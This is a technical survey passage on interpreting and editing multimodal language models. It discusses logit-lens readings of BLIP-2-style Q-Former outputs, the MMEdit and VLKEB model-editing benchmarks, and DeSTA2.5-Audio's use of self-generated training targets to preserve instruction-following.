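
In a per-patch model, each visual token corresponds to an image patch, so a researcher can check a token's description by looking at that patch. *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) relies on this correspondence to link each patch with words. A query output has no corresponding patch, so the GPT-5 evaluation would have no region to mark with a red box. Krojer and colleagues warn that models with a Q-Former may give different results, and no published study appears to have applied LatentLens to query outputs.

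A researcher could still compare the words with the whole picture, but chance matches would be a bigger problem. Five words for each of 32 outputs make 160 words, and some of these, such as "green" or "background", will probably fit a photograph of a dog on a lawn by chance. The researcher could correct for this by also judging the same words against an unrelated photograph and counting only the difference. There may also be few real matches to find, because Li and colleagues never trained BLIP-2's query outputs to resemble words.

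Several groups have tried the older lenses. Huo and colleagues applied the logit lens to InstructBLIP and described one example in detail, an aerial image of a place in New York. For the second of the 32 visual tokens, the candidates in the intermediate layers included "Hermann" and "Baltimore". They take these place names as a sign that the language model represents related concepts, but this is one image and Baltimore is the wrong city, so it could easily be a coincidence. Their average over many images is more informative. In nearly every layer, the predictions were spread over more words at visual tokens than at text tokens, which fits their suggestion that a visual token is a mixture of concepts.

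Jiang, Kachinthaya and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations*, avoided the problem of the missing patch by testing whether an object was anywhere in the picture. They scored each object by the highest probability that the logit lens gave its name at any visual token in any layer. In 5,000 captions by InstructBLIP, this score separated real objects from invented ones much better than the model's confidence when it wrote the word. Average precision, which measures how well a score ranks real objects above invented ones, was 47% higher for InstructBLIP and 22% higher for LLaVA. The query outputs, or the vectors that the language model computes from them, therefore contain readable information about objects. The researchers tried to locate objects within the picture only with LLaVA, which has a per-patch connector.

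In SALMONN, a model that answers questions about speech and other sounds, each Q-Former output has a known position in the recording. The Q-Former processes the recording in short windows, so each output covers about a third of a second. In *Transcribe, Translate, or Transliterate*, Ògúnrèmí, Manning and colleagues (2025) could therefore compare the vocabulary entry nearest each output with the word spoken at that moment. In SALMONN and two models with per-patch connectors, they could relate at most about half of the spoken words to the nearest vocabulary entries, and the share varied by model and language. Over 90% of SALMONN's nearest entries were English, regardless of the language spoken. For the Yorùbá word "pé", the nearest entry was "pied", which sounds similar.

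A query transformer's outputs can correspond to locations in the input if each query draws on only one part of it. An image Q-Former could use windows too, but its queries would then no longer all be able to draw on the whole picture. SALMONN also adds LoRA to its language model, so its results don't come from a fully frozen system.

### Does the readable token cause the answer?

If LatentLens describes a token as "ball" and the model answers that the dog has a ball, the answer may still depend on other tokens, or on the language model's learned associations about what dogs usually have. Krojer and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether their descriptions correspond to anything that affects the output. They tried setting either the interpretable or the uninterpretable tokens to zero, but some language models behaved strangely, and they left the preliminary results out. The caption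 scores are another reason for caution, because the models with DINOv2 had tokens about as interpretable as the others but scored only 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10, against 6.6 to 7.1 for the models with CLIP or SigLIP.

Removing tokens gives more direct evidence. Fan and colleagues found that about 40% of the visual tokens in per-patch models are nearly the same for every image, and that removing them doesn't lower performance. One group of these tokens is closest to the embedding of the fragment "jav". The remaining 60% is close to the share of tokens interpretable with LatentLens in LLaVA-1.5, though nobody has shown that these are the same tokens.

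A token can also be correctly interpreted as an object without determining the model's answer about that object. Cui and colleagues tried to reverse the model's answer about which object was on the left by swapping visual tokens between two pictures. This worked when they swapped the tokens for whole strips of the image, but not reliably when they swapped only those on the objects.

For query outputs, the best causal evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues. They took the language model's vector $t$ for an object's name and subtracted its direction from every visual token $k$ that pointed partly the same way:

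$$k' = k - \alpha\, \frac{k \cdot t}{\lVert t \rVert^2}\, t$$

If $k = (3, 4)$ and $t = (1, 0)$, setting $\alpha = 1$ gives (0, 4), which has no component in the object's direction. They used $\alpha = 1.5$ for InstructBLIP, which gives (−1.5, 4) and pushes the token away from the object. They made this edit just after the first layer of the language model, where the vectors are still close to the query outputs.

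When applied to one object at a time, the edit removed 83.3% of the invented objects from InstructBLIP's captions but only 16.2% of the real ones. Jiang and colleagues suggest that invented objects are represented more weakly. The language model may also still be able to infer real objects from other directions, such as those for their parts or surroundings.

The experiment shows that editing the query outputs along a word's direction in the language model's space can change what InstructBLIP writes about a picture. It doesn't show which output was responsible, because the edit applied to all 32 at once. For the red ball, a researcher could edit one output at a time and check whether "ball" disappears from the caption, then repeat the test with a direction of the same length for an unrelated word. If the outputs that LatentLens describes as "ball" had a larger effect than the others, its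 descriptions would help researchers decide where to make a correction.

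## MMEdit: correcting a wrong answer in the connector or in the language model

Suppose BLIP-2 receives the picture of the dog on the lawn and answers that the ball is blue, when it is red. A developer could correct the answer by editing the Q-Former or the language model. *Model editing* means changing a trained model so that it gives a chosen answer to a particular input, without full retraining and with as little effect as possible on other inputs. *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2023) compares edits to the two components and introduces MMEdit, a benchmark for such edits.

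### How MMEdit scores an edit

Let $f(i, x; \theta)$ be the answer that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to question $x$ about image $i$. An edit specifies an image $i_e$, a question $x_e$ and the desired answer $y_e$, and it changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta_e$. Each score is the percentage of tests in which an equation holds.

| Measure | Equation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | $f(i_e, x_e; \theta_e) = y_e$ | The model now answers "red" |
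| Text generality | $f(i_e, x_r; \theta_e) = f(i_e, x_e; \theta_e)$ | A reworded question gets the same answer |
| Image generality | $f(i_r, x_e; \theta_e) = f(i_e, x_e; \theta_e)$ | A similar picture of a dog with a red ball gets the same answer |
| Textual locality | $f(x; \theta_e) = f(x; \theta)$ | A question about a television series, with no image, gets the same answer as before the edit |
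| Multimodal locality | $f(i_v, x_v; \theta_e) = f(i_v, x_v; \theta)$ | A question about a wine bottle in another picture gets the same answer as before the edit |

The locality scores measure whether the edited model gives the same answers as the original, not whether those answers are correct, so a wrong answer counts as a success if it stays the same. This matters for multimodal locality, which Cheng and colleagues measured on OK-VQA, where BLIP-2 with OPT gets most answers wrong.

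The edits come from VQAv2 questions and COCO captions on which BLIP-2 did badly. The test set has 2,093 edits to answers and 1,000 edits to captions. A language model reworded the questions, and an image generator made similar pictures from captions. Cheng and colleagues edited both the OPT version of BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, which connects BLIP-2's encoder and Q-Former to Vicuna.

Some of the edits don't correct a mistake. *Beyond Binary Edits* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, shows an example where a caption about a pizza's toppings must be changed to one about its four slices. Both captions could be true of the same pizza. Reliability therefore measures whether a developer can impose a new answer, even when the old one wasn't wrong.

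### Fine-tuning the Q-Former or the last language layer

The simplest way to edit is to fine-tune one part of the model on the desired answer. The table gives the results for visual questions, in percent. Reliability here is the share of correct tokens in the answer.

| Model | Part tuned | Reliability | Text generality | Textual locality | Multimodal locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Connector (Q-Former) | 61.0 | 50.2 | 100.0 | 8.5 |
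| BLIP-2 | Last language layer | 58.0 | 49.2 | 21.7 | 3.1 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Connector | 72.5 | 60.0 | 100.0 | 9.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Last language layer | 70.1 | 55.7 | 72.6 | 15.8 |

Token-level accuracy overstates how well some of these edits work. In MiniGPT-4, tuning the last language layer produced the exact answer in only 0.1% of cases, and tuning the connector did so in 36.3%. For BLIP-2, the exact-match scores are close to the scores in the table.

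Tuning only the connector gives 100% textual locality because text-only inputs bypass it, so a lower score would have pointed to a bug in the code. Tuning the last language layer can change text-only answers, and in BLIP-2 it changed nearly four in five of them.

The 8.5% is the share of answers about unrelated images that stayed the same after the edit. The Q-Former processes every image with the same weights, so a change that corrects the colour of one ball can alter the visual tokens for any other image.

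The formula for weight gradients from the discussion of BLIP-2's training shows how this happens. Suppose a layer in the connector multiplies its input by $W$, and the edited example gives it the input $a_e$. One step of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ changes the weights by $\Delta W = -\eta\,\delta\, a_e^{\top}$. For a different input $a$, the layer's output then changes by

$$\Delta W\, a = -\eta\,(a_e \cdot a)\,\delta$$

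The size of the change for an input $a$ depends on its dot product with $a_e$, the input from the picture used for the edit. Suppose, for illustration, that $a_e = (3, 4)$. The dot product is 25 for that picture and 24 for another picture with $a = (4, 3)$, so the second picture's output changes 96% as much and in the same direction. Only an input at right angles to $a_e$, such as $(4, -3)$, is unaffected. Large dot products between different images' inputs are likely in the Q-Former, because its 32 queries start out the same for every image.

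A text-only question passes through the last language layer but not through the connector layer, so editing that language layer can also change answers to text-only questions.

How far an edit spreads also depends on the training settings. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Analysis Meets Model Editing*, fine-tuned BLIP-2's last language layer on the same visual questions and got very different results, with 24.9% reliability, 98.9% textual locality and 89.6% multimodal locality. The layer and the benchmark are the same, so the training settings probably explain most of the difference. An edit that hardly changes the model preserves its other answers but often fails to correct the wrong one. The 8.5% is therefore a result of one training recipe, while the 100% would hold under any recipe that changes only the connector.

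### MEND and the choice of place

MEND, a method from text-only model editing, tries to avoid this trade-off. It trains small helper networks to turn the gradient for an edit into a better weight change. Each gradient is a product of the two vectors $\delta$ and $a_e$, so the helpers can process these vectors instead of the whole matrix. Their training penalizes changes to unrelated answers, so they can, in effect, learn to replace $a_e$ with a vector that has a small dot product with most other inputs.

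Cheng and colleagues applied MEND to BLIP-2's language model and measured 99.4% reliability, 99.9% textual locality and 96.7% multimodal locality. When they applied it to the Q-Former, which they call the vision module, reliability was only 65.2%.

The MMEdit paper attributes this gap to the architecture. It argues that an edit to the last language layer acts directly on the output, whereas an edit to the vision module has less effect because it changes only the language model's input. The paper's fine-tuning results don't fit this explanation well, because tuning the Q-Former scored 3 points higher on reliability than tuning the last language layer.

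A second benchmark, *VLKEB* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), gives stronger evidence against the explanation. It uses real photographs of people, places and other things, and edits the model's answer about what each one shows. In one example, the answer for a picture of Wichita Falls has to become "Fort Smith". The test of image locality is also harder, because the unrelated pictures resemble the edited one. All scores are in percent.

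| Model | Part tuned | Reliability | Textual locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 99.33 | 99.99 | 5.30 |
| BLIP-2 | Last language layer | 99.75 | 71.10 | 19.90 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 100.00 | 99.99 | 20.26 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Last language layer | 99.60 | 90.17 | 35.39 |

Fifteen training steps on the Q-Former were enough to impose almost any answer. Changing only the language model's input is therefore no great obstacle, and the 65.2% probably has more to do with MEND than with the Q-Former. Its helper networks may find it harder to learn from gradients that have passed back through the whole language model, though it would take a separate experiment to confirm this. (The missing 0.01 points of textual locality are probably a matter of rounding, since nothing on the text-only path had changed.)

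Which edit preserves more answers about other images depends on the model and the benchmark. In BLIP-2, tuning the Q-Former preserved more of these answers than tuning the language layer on MMEdit, but fewer on VLKEB. In MiniGPT-4, tuning the language layer preserved more on both benchmarks. A developer therefore can't assume that either edit is safer for image answers. The consistent advantage of editing the connector is that text-only answers stay the same.

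Once a developer edits the language model, it is no longer frozen, so any claim about its behaviour on text needs measurements to support it. MEND's textual locality on MMEdit was 99.94%, so about one text-only answer in 1,700 changed. That is a good result, but it applies to questions from one dataset. On the caption edits, textual locality was 94.5%.

Two other methods in the comparison leave the language model's weights unchanged, but neither guarantees locality. IKE puts the corrected fact and some worked examples into the prompt, and this change to the text lowered textual locality to 48.8%. SERAC stores edits in a memory, and a classifier decides for each input whether to send it to a second model that uses them. Its textual locality was 100%, but its multimodal locality was 2.9%. Huang and colleagues explain a similar result on their benchmark by noting that questions about different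 pictures are often worded alike, so the classifier treats an unrelated question as part of the edit.

### Related questions and successive edits

An edited Q-Former could produce the answer "Fort Smith" in two ways. Its visual tokens might now represent Fort Smith, much as they would if the image showed that city. Or they might act as a soft prompt that makes the language model write those words, without otherwise representing the city.

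Huang and colleagues provide some evidence on this with a measure they call *portability*. For example, they edit the model to identify the person in a photograph as the actor Andre Braugher, then ask in which city that person was born. If the visual tokens represent the new person, a language model that knows Braugher's birthplace should be able to answer.

| Model | Connector tuned | Before the edit | After tuning the connector | After tuning the last language layer |
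|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 | Q-Former | 26.7 | 27.8 | 17.5 |
| MiniGPT-4 | Q-Former | 38.4 | 37.0 | 28.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | Per-patch network | 40.4 | 53.7 | 32.5 |

Scores before the edit are well above zero because the unedited model can already predict part of the answer from the text. Tuning the Q-Former barely changed the score, which fits the soft-prompt explanation. Tuning LLaVA's per-patch connector raised it by 13 points, even though LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 both use versions of Vicuna. LLaVA's training also included visual instructions, so the connector may not be the only reason for the difference. Tuning the last language layer lowered the score in all three models, perhaps because the model had learned to give the edited answer to other questions too.

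A system in use would need many corrections over time. Huang and colleagues therefore also made a series of edits without restoring the original weights, and tested each edit after a certain number of later ones. The results for BLIP-2, in percent, are:

| Part tuned | Later edits | Reliability | Textual locality | Image locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | 0 | 99.5 | 100.0 | 5.9 |
| Q-Former | 10 | 28.0 | 100.0 | 1.3 |
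| Q-Former | 100 | 30.8 | 100.0 | 1.2 |
| Last language layer | 0 | 100.0 | 72.2 | 20.2 |
| Last language layer | 10 | 57.5 | 34.7 | 4.4 |
| Last language layer | 100 | 47.2 | 18.5 | 1.2 |

The guarantee for text-only answers holds however many times the Q-Former is edited, but ten later edits undid most of the corrections. Edits to the language layer lasted somewhat longer, and they increasingly damaged text-only answers as they accumulated. MEND failed altogether after about 50 successive edits to BLIP-2, when the model's outputs stopped being valid numbers. MEND's helper networks had learned to edit the original weights, and by then the weights had changed too much.

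### Editing visual vectors inside the language model

Chen and colleagues looked for a better place to edit by measuring how much each layer of the language model contributes to the answer. Their method resembles the logit lens, but it applies the unembedding matrix to the update from a single attention or feed-forward module, not to the full vector. For an update $r$ and the correct word $o$, the contribution is

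$$C_o(r) = \sqrt{p_o(r) \cdot s_o(r)}$$

where $p_o(r)$ is the probability that the update alone would give the word, and $s_o(r)$ is the word's score divided by the largest absolute score from any module. An update with a probability of 0.04 and a relative score of 0.25 has a contribution of $\sqrt{0.01} = 0.1$.

In BLIP-2, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, the deeper layers contributed more than the early ones. When the researchers replaced the correct words with wrong ones, the contributions fell to about a tenth, so the measure responds to the answer. But it counts only what a module adds directly to the final prediction, not how an early layer prepares information for a later one, so a layer with a low contribution may still be important.

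Chen and colleagues also mapped which visual tokens the deeper layers draw on, and found that these tokens lie on the objects relevant to the question. They made these maps for LLaVA, whose visual tokens correspond to positions in the image. Their results for BLIP-2 identify layers but not image regions.

They then built an editor, VisEdit, which inserts a small trained module, an *adapter*, between two layers of the language model and leaves the weights of the Q-Former and the language model unchanged. For each edit, the adapter stores the vectors that the model computes from the image, the question and the desired answer. For a new input, cross-attention uses these stored vectors to change the visual vectors at that layer. A second small network sets how strongly each visual vector is changed, and training pushes this strength towards zero for unrelated inputs. Training the adapter took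 about two days on two GPUs, after which it could process new edits without further training.

Because the adapter changes only visual vectors, a text-only input gives it nothing to change, and textual locality is again 100% by design. On MMEdit's visual questions, VisEdit's reliability in BLIP-2 was 98.8% and its multimodal locality 92.3%. The position of the adapter made a moderate difference:

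| Layer of BLIP-2's language model | Reliability | Multimodal locality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.1 | 84.5 |
| 10 | 96.4 | 85.8 |
| 19 | 98.8 | 92.3 |
| 30 | 86.2 | 86.0 |

An adapter at the start of the language model, where the visual vectors are still close to the query outputs, was more reliable than one near the end. This is further evidence against the idea that edits work better closer to the output.

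*DualEdit* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses two adapters, one for text vectors at layer 16 and one for visual vectors at layer 19. A *gate* computes the cosine similarity between the last-token vectors of the new input and the edited example. The adapters run only if this similarity exceeds a threshold, 0.8 for BLIP-2; otherwise the original model runs unchanged.

| Version of DualEdit in BLIP-2 | Reliability | Textual locality | Multimodal locality |
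|---|---|---|---|
| Both adapters, no gate | 98.3 | 90.5 | 72.0 |
| Both adapters, with gate | 98.3 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Visual adapter only, with gate | 95.9 | 100.0 | 99.9 |

Nearly all of the improvement in locality comes from the gate. With both adapters, text locality was measured at 100% but is not guaranteed, because an unrelated text question that passed the gate would go through the text adapter. Using only the visual adapter guarantees 100% text locality but lowers reliability by 2.4 points.

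MMEdit is an easy test for a gate. Its locality questions are about unrelated topics, so the gate has to distinguish, for example, a question about a ball from one about a brand of wine. A harder test would ask about the colour of a ball in two different pictures, with different correct answers. VLKEB's similar pictures come closer to this case, but Shi and colleagues tested DualEdit only on MMEdit's two tasks.

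### Locality in the 2026 papers

Researchers were still editing BLIP-2 (with OPT) and MiniGPT-4 in 2026. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning*, present ODEdit, an addition to existing editors that penalizes edits whose effects vary too much between contexts. *Beyond Binary Edits* presents another addition, ASAM, which slightly alters the edited example's vectors in the directions that most disturb the answer, then trains the model to represent all the variants alike. Both are meant mainly to make an edit carry over to reworded questions and similar images.

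The table compares single edits to BLIP-2 on MMEdit's visual questions. UniKE both changes the model's weights and adds a memory, and WISE stores edits in an added memory.

| Method | Source | Reliability | Textual locality | Multimodal locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Q-Former | Cheng and colleagues | 61.0 | 100.0 | 8.5 |
| MEND in the language model | Cheng and colleagues | 99.4 | 99.9 | 96.7 |
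| VisEdit | Chen and colleagues | 98.8 | 100.0 | 92.3 |
| VisEdit | Shi and colleagues | 97.3 | 100.0 | 84.9 |
| DualEdit | Shi and colleagues | 98.3 | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| UniKE with ODEdit | Su and colleagues | 96.6 | 96.2 | 93.3 |
| MEND with ODEdit | Su and colleagues | 97.6 | 99.5 | 91.8 |
| MEND with ASAM | *Beyond Binary Edits* | 96.0 | 99.7 | 93.8 |
| WISE with ASAM | *Beyond Binary Edits* | 99.0 | 100.0 | 9.7 |

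The locality problem has eased for single edits and unrelated images, where several methods now correct an answer and preserve more than 90% of the others. But MEND could already do this in 2023, and some methods from 2026 still change nine in ten answers about other images. The clearest progress is in editing the visual side of the model, where locality rose from 8.5% to above 90%. VisEdit and DualEdit achieved this by modifying visual vectors inside the language model, which doesn't make the Q-Former's own weights any easier to edit.

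Small differences in the table mean little, because results for the same method vary widely between papers. The two scores for VisEdit differ by 7 points. WISE without additions had a textual locality of 40.9% in Su and colleagues' tests and 100% in those of *Beyond Binary Edits*. Both papers give the unedited BLIP-2 a multimodal locality of 92.8%. By the definition above, it should be 100%, since a model always agrees with itself, so their scores must measure something slightly different from agreement with the original model.

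Successive edits remain difficult. After ten edits to BLIP-2, UniKE with ODEdit still had 89.8% reliability and 87.5% multimodal locality. After 100 edits, WISE with ASAM had 51.2% reliability and 3.4% multimodal locality, lower than the 7.3% locality of WISE alone.

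## DeSTA2.5-Audio: frozen weights and preserved behaviour

Training or editing a connector doesn't change a frozen language model's answers to text-only questions. But a model that follows instructions and refuses harmful requests may stop doing so when the connector puts vectors from an image or a sound before the question. In *DeSTA2.5-Audio*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to preserve these behaviours when the input includes sound, mainly through their choice of training targets.

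### Sixty-four vectors and a transcript

DeSTA2.5-Audio answers questions about speech, environmental sounds and music. Its encoder comes from Whisper-large-v3, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Its language model is the instruction-tuned, 8-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Both stay frozen, and a Q-Former with six layers and 64 queries connects them.

The Q-Former draws on four layers of the encoder (8, 16, 24 and 32), because different depths of an audio encoder contain different kinds of information. For each layer $\ell$ it computes 64 outputs $f^{(\ell)}$, and the system then averages the four sets:

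$$F = \text{Linear}\Big(\sum_{\ell} \alpha^{(\ell)} f^{(\ell)}\Big), \qquad \sum_{\ell} \alpha^{(\ell)} = 1$$

The weights $\alpha^{(\ell)}$ are learned and don't depend on the recording. Each of the 64 vectors that Llama receives mixes information from four depths of the encoder, so a researcher can't tell from a vector alone which depth a detail came from.

Lu and colleagues trained 131 million of the system's 8.8 billion weights, or 1.5%. They used about 7,000 hours of audio from 50 public datasets, most of it speech, and training took five days on eight A100 GPUs.

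Speech can also reach Llama as text. If a small detector finds speech in a recording, Whisper's decoder (the half of Whisper that writes text) transcribes it, and the system places the transcript's ordinary token embeddings after the 64 query outputs. Unlike the image in BLIP-2, the spoken words can therefore bypass the Q-Former. The Q-Former probably has little need to extract them and can specialize in other information, such as the speaker's tone or background noise.

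### SALMONN and task over-fitting

*SALMONN* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier system that shows what Lu and colleagues wanted to avoid. It connects two frozen audio encoders to Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion weights. Its Q-Former applies a single query to each short window of audio, so a 30-second recording gives 88 vectors in chronological order, while DeSTA2.5-Audio's 64 outputs have no fixed places in time.

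Tang and colleagues trained only about 33 million weights, those in the Q-Former and in Vicuna's LoRA matrices. They trained them first on transcribing speech and captioning sounds, and then on a wider set of tasks with written instructions.

The result was good at these tasks and bad at almost anything else. Asked to write a story based on a recording, it never did so, and it followed the instruction in only 29% of tests with spoken questions. It often responded as if the user had asked for a transcript or a caption. Tang and colleagues call this *task over-fitting* and explain it with Bayes' rule. For a sound $X$, an instruction $I$ and an answer $Y$,

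$$P(Y \mid X, I) = \frac{P(Y \mid X)\; P(I \mid Y, X)}{P(I \mid X)}$$

The first factor is the probability of the answer given the sound alone. Suppose that training has raised it to 0.9 for the transcript and left it at 0.0001 for a certain story. The instruction "write a story" fits the story far better, so let the second factor be 0.5 for the story and 0.001 for the transcript. The products are 0.00005 and 0.0009, and the transcript is still 18 times as likely. (These numbers are invented.)

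Tang and colleagues' remedy was to reduce the scaling factor that multiplies LoRA's matrices. They had trained SALMONN with a factor of 4. When they lowered it to about 2 in the finished model, SALMONN began to write stories and answer spoken questions, but it got considerably worse at the tasks it had been trained on.

To get both, they had the model with LoRA turned down write twelve stories about recordings, then restored LoRA to full strength and trained the model for twelve steps, using one story per step. SALMONN then followed the story instruction every time and the spoken questions 98% of the time. Its word error rate on clean speech stayed at 2.1%.

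### Targets that the frozen model writes itself

Those twelve stories came from SALMONN itself. Lu and colleagues apply the same idea to all of their training data, with the unmodified language model as the writer:

1. They turn a recording's labels into a text description. For one three-second clip, it contains the words "If not me, then who?" and notes that the speaker is female and sad, and talks slowly and very quietly.
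2. They add a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 7,000. Here it asks for a brief description of the core of the clip.
3. Llama answers from the text alone. For this clip, it describes a melancholic, introspective tone and a question about identity and purpose.
4. They replace the description with the recording, keep the prompt, and train the Q-Former to make Llama produce the same answer.

The loss is the same as in BLIP-2's second stage, except that the prompt is added and Llama's answer replaces the caption. Repeating the first three steps for about 5 million combinations of recording and prompt produced the training set. For most speech clips, Llama receives a transcript during training too, so the Q-Former only has to add the sadness and the quiet voice.

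Different models describe the same clip differently, so it matters which model writes the answer. Given the same description and prompt as Llama, Qwen2.5 (a language model from Alibaba) lists the speaker's sex, volume, speed and pitch. To make a frozen Llama write that, the query outputs would have to both convey the clip and act as a soft prompt for Qwen's style. When Llama writes the answers itself, the query outputs only have to convey the clip. Lu and colleagues also know that a suitable input exists, because Llama already produced the answer from the text description.

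As with BLIP-2's captions, the Q-Former learns to extract only what the answers depend on. Llama's answer about the sad speaker doesn't mention her sex, so this example does little to teach the Q-Former to extract it. Another prompt about the same clip might produce an answer that does mention it, which is one reason to use thousands of prompts. When Lu and colleagues trained a version with a single prompt, which asked what one can hear, accuracy on simple questions about speakers, emotions, animals and languages fell from 72.5% to 56.0%.

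### Measuring instruction-following with sound

A system that gives a wrong answer about a recording may have misinterpreted the recording or the request. Lu, Kuan and Lee (2025), in *Speech-IFEval*, separate these errors by adding an instruction that has nothing to do with the sound. They might ask for a transcript in capital letters and check only whether the response is in capitals. The *instruction-following rate* is the average over three kinds of task: closed questions, creative writing and step-by-step reasoning.

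For comparison, they give the original language model the same instruction with a text description of the recording, and compute the relative change:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{rate with sound} - \text{rate with text}}{\text{rate with text}}$$

| System | Rate with sound | Rate of its language model with text | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 93.89% | 93.52% | +0.40% |
| SALMONN | 36.89% | 74.07% | −50.20% |

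The gain of 0.40% is too small to count as an improvement, but DeSTA2.5-Audio lost no measurable ability, while SALMONN lost half of Vicuna's. The same group made the benchmark and DeSTA2.5-Audio, but a program checks most of the demands, so scoring involves little judgement.

Lu, Kuan and Lee also turned down SALMONN's LoRA.

| Strength of LoRA | Instruction-following rate | $\Delta$ | Word error rate | Speaker's gender correct |
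|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 36.89% | −50.20% | 2.64% | 72.5% |
| 1/2 | 64.26% | −13.24% | 4.87% | 14.5% |
| 1/8 | 68.06% | −8.12% | 11.07% | 1.5% |
| 1/32 | 65.86% | −11.08% | 13.42% | 0.0% |

Most of the lost ability returned, but transcription got worse and the gender recognition score fell to near zero. Guessing would give about 50%, so the system appears to have stopped naming a gender at all. SALMONN's Q-Former was trained together with LoRA and seems to depend on it.

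In the last row, Vicuna is nearly back to its original weights but still follows instructions 11% less often than it does with a text description. LoRA can hardly explain much of that loss. The remaining loss probably comes from the vectors the Q-Former puts in front of the instruction.

### Changing who writes the targets

DeSTA2.5-Audio and SALMONN differ in their language models, data, connectors and use of transcripts, so comparing them can't show that self-generated targets caused the difference in their results. Two other systems in Speech-IFEval, BLSP-emo and DiVA, also trained on responses from their own language models, and both still lost about 18%.

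Lu and colleagues therefore ran controlled experiments on 500,000 combinations of recording and prompt, changing only which model wrote the answers and whether Llama had LoRA. *Perplexity* measures how improbable the answers are under Llama. A perplexity of 1.61 means Llama gives each token a probability of about 62% on average (1/1.61), and 3.54 means about 28%. MMAU tests audio understanding, and the multi-step questions require combining a sound with general knowledge, for example to decide whether the animal in the recording is a mammal.

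| Answers written by | LoRA in Llama | Perplexity | MMAU | Multi-step questions | Instruction-following | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | No | 1.61 | 54.40 | 61.25 | 91.51 | −2.15% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 2.20 | 52.00 | 67.35 | 89.73 | −4.06% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | No | 3.54 | – | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 12B | No | 4.85 | 47.50 | 32.25 | 90.92 | −2.79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | Yes | 1.61 | 55.50 | 64.85 | 91.17 | −2.52% |
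| Qwen2.5 7B | Yes | 3.54 | 55.60 | 52.85 | 84.07 | −10.11% |

The third row has no scores because the system produced repetitive or meaningless text after the fourth pass through the data. Llama's weights hadn't changed. Freezing a language model therefore doesn't preserve its behaviour when sound is present, because a badly trained connector can still make it produce nonsense.

Qwen's answers weren't bad in themselves, since a model built on a frozen Qwen and trained on them scored 57.3 on MMAU. Lu and colleagues attribute the collapse to the mismatch between Qwen's style and Llama's. That can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma's answers had a higher perplexity than Qwen's and the run trained on them didn't collapse. Each row reports a single run, so the run that collapsed might not have done so with another random seed.

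Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is All You Need*, made a similar swap with a per-frame connector, the audio counterpart of a per-patch connector. They trained it for a frozen Qwen3 on answers from the older Qwen2.5. Using these instead of Qwen3's own answers lowered the MMAU score from 60.6 to 54.7 and a score for following instructions about audio from 67.7 to 61.1, but neither score collapsed. Mismatched targets seem to do harm, but a complete breakdown is the exception. The two Qwen models may also be closer in style than Qwen and Llama.

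With LoRA, Llama could learn from Qwen's answers without breaking down, and it scored slightly higher on MMAU than when Llama was frozen and the training answers were its own. However, its instruction-following rate was 9.5 points lower than that of Llama given text, a relative drop of 10.1%. Lu and colleagues suggest that in such cases LoRA mainly learns the other model's style, which would also explain why reducing LoRA's strength helped SALMONN.

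LoRA did almost no measurable damage when Llama wrote the answers (fifth row). Freezing the weights is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient to preserve most of a language model's behaviour. It still has the advantage that the text-only path needs no test. The −2.52% comes from one benchmark with sound, so it doesn't cover plain text.

Training a model on its own answers does not always give the best results. Answers from the 70-billion-weight Llama led to better results on the multi-step questions but slightly worse instruction-following. The larger model probably writes more informative answers in a style close enough for the smaller one to reproduce.

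### What happens around layer 22

Lu and colleagues also measured how closely Llama's internal vectors for a sound match those for a description of it. They gave Llama a recording, followed by a request to summarize the audio in one word, and took the vector at the last position of the prompt. They did the same for sentences such as "The speaker is a male" and chose the sentence whose vector was most similar to the recording's.

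| | Guessing | Most similar vector, last layer | Llama's written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker's gender | 50.0% | 95.2% | 89.2% |
| Emotion | 20.0% | 56.2% | 62.2% |
| Animal | 11.1% | 66.2% | 58.8% |

For gender and animals, predictions from the vectors were more accurate than the written answers, so some of Llama's mistakes occur after it has the relevant information. In the run that collapsed, predictions from the vectors were little better than guessing (58.6%, 20.4% and 15.2%). That connector had both disrupted Llama's output and failed to convey the sounds.

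When Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison at every layer of the trained system, accuracy stayed near chance in the early layers and rose sharply around layer 22 of 32. They conclude that the model gradually integrates sound with text in its deeper layers rather than matching them at its input.

This result is compatible with LatentLens, which found words for most visual tokens at the language model's input. LatentLens examines the visual tokens themselves, while Lu and colleagues examine the last position of the prompt, where the text is the same for every recording. At the input, the vector at that position is identical for a barking dog and a sad speaker, so accuracy has to start at chance even if all 64 query outputs are perfectly readable. It can rise only after attention has carried information from the audio vectors to the last position. The sharp rise may mark the layers where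 Llama forms its one-word summary.

Evidence from single audio positions is mixed. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) applied the logit lens to Ultravox, a speech model that also uses Llama 3.1 8B but has no Q-Former. Only 1% of the words the lens returned at layer 16 were in the transcript, rising to 8% at layer 20, 15% at layer 24 and 34% at layer 31. The increase occurs close to the depth that Lu and colleagues found, though the logit lens favours late layers because it detects predictions.

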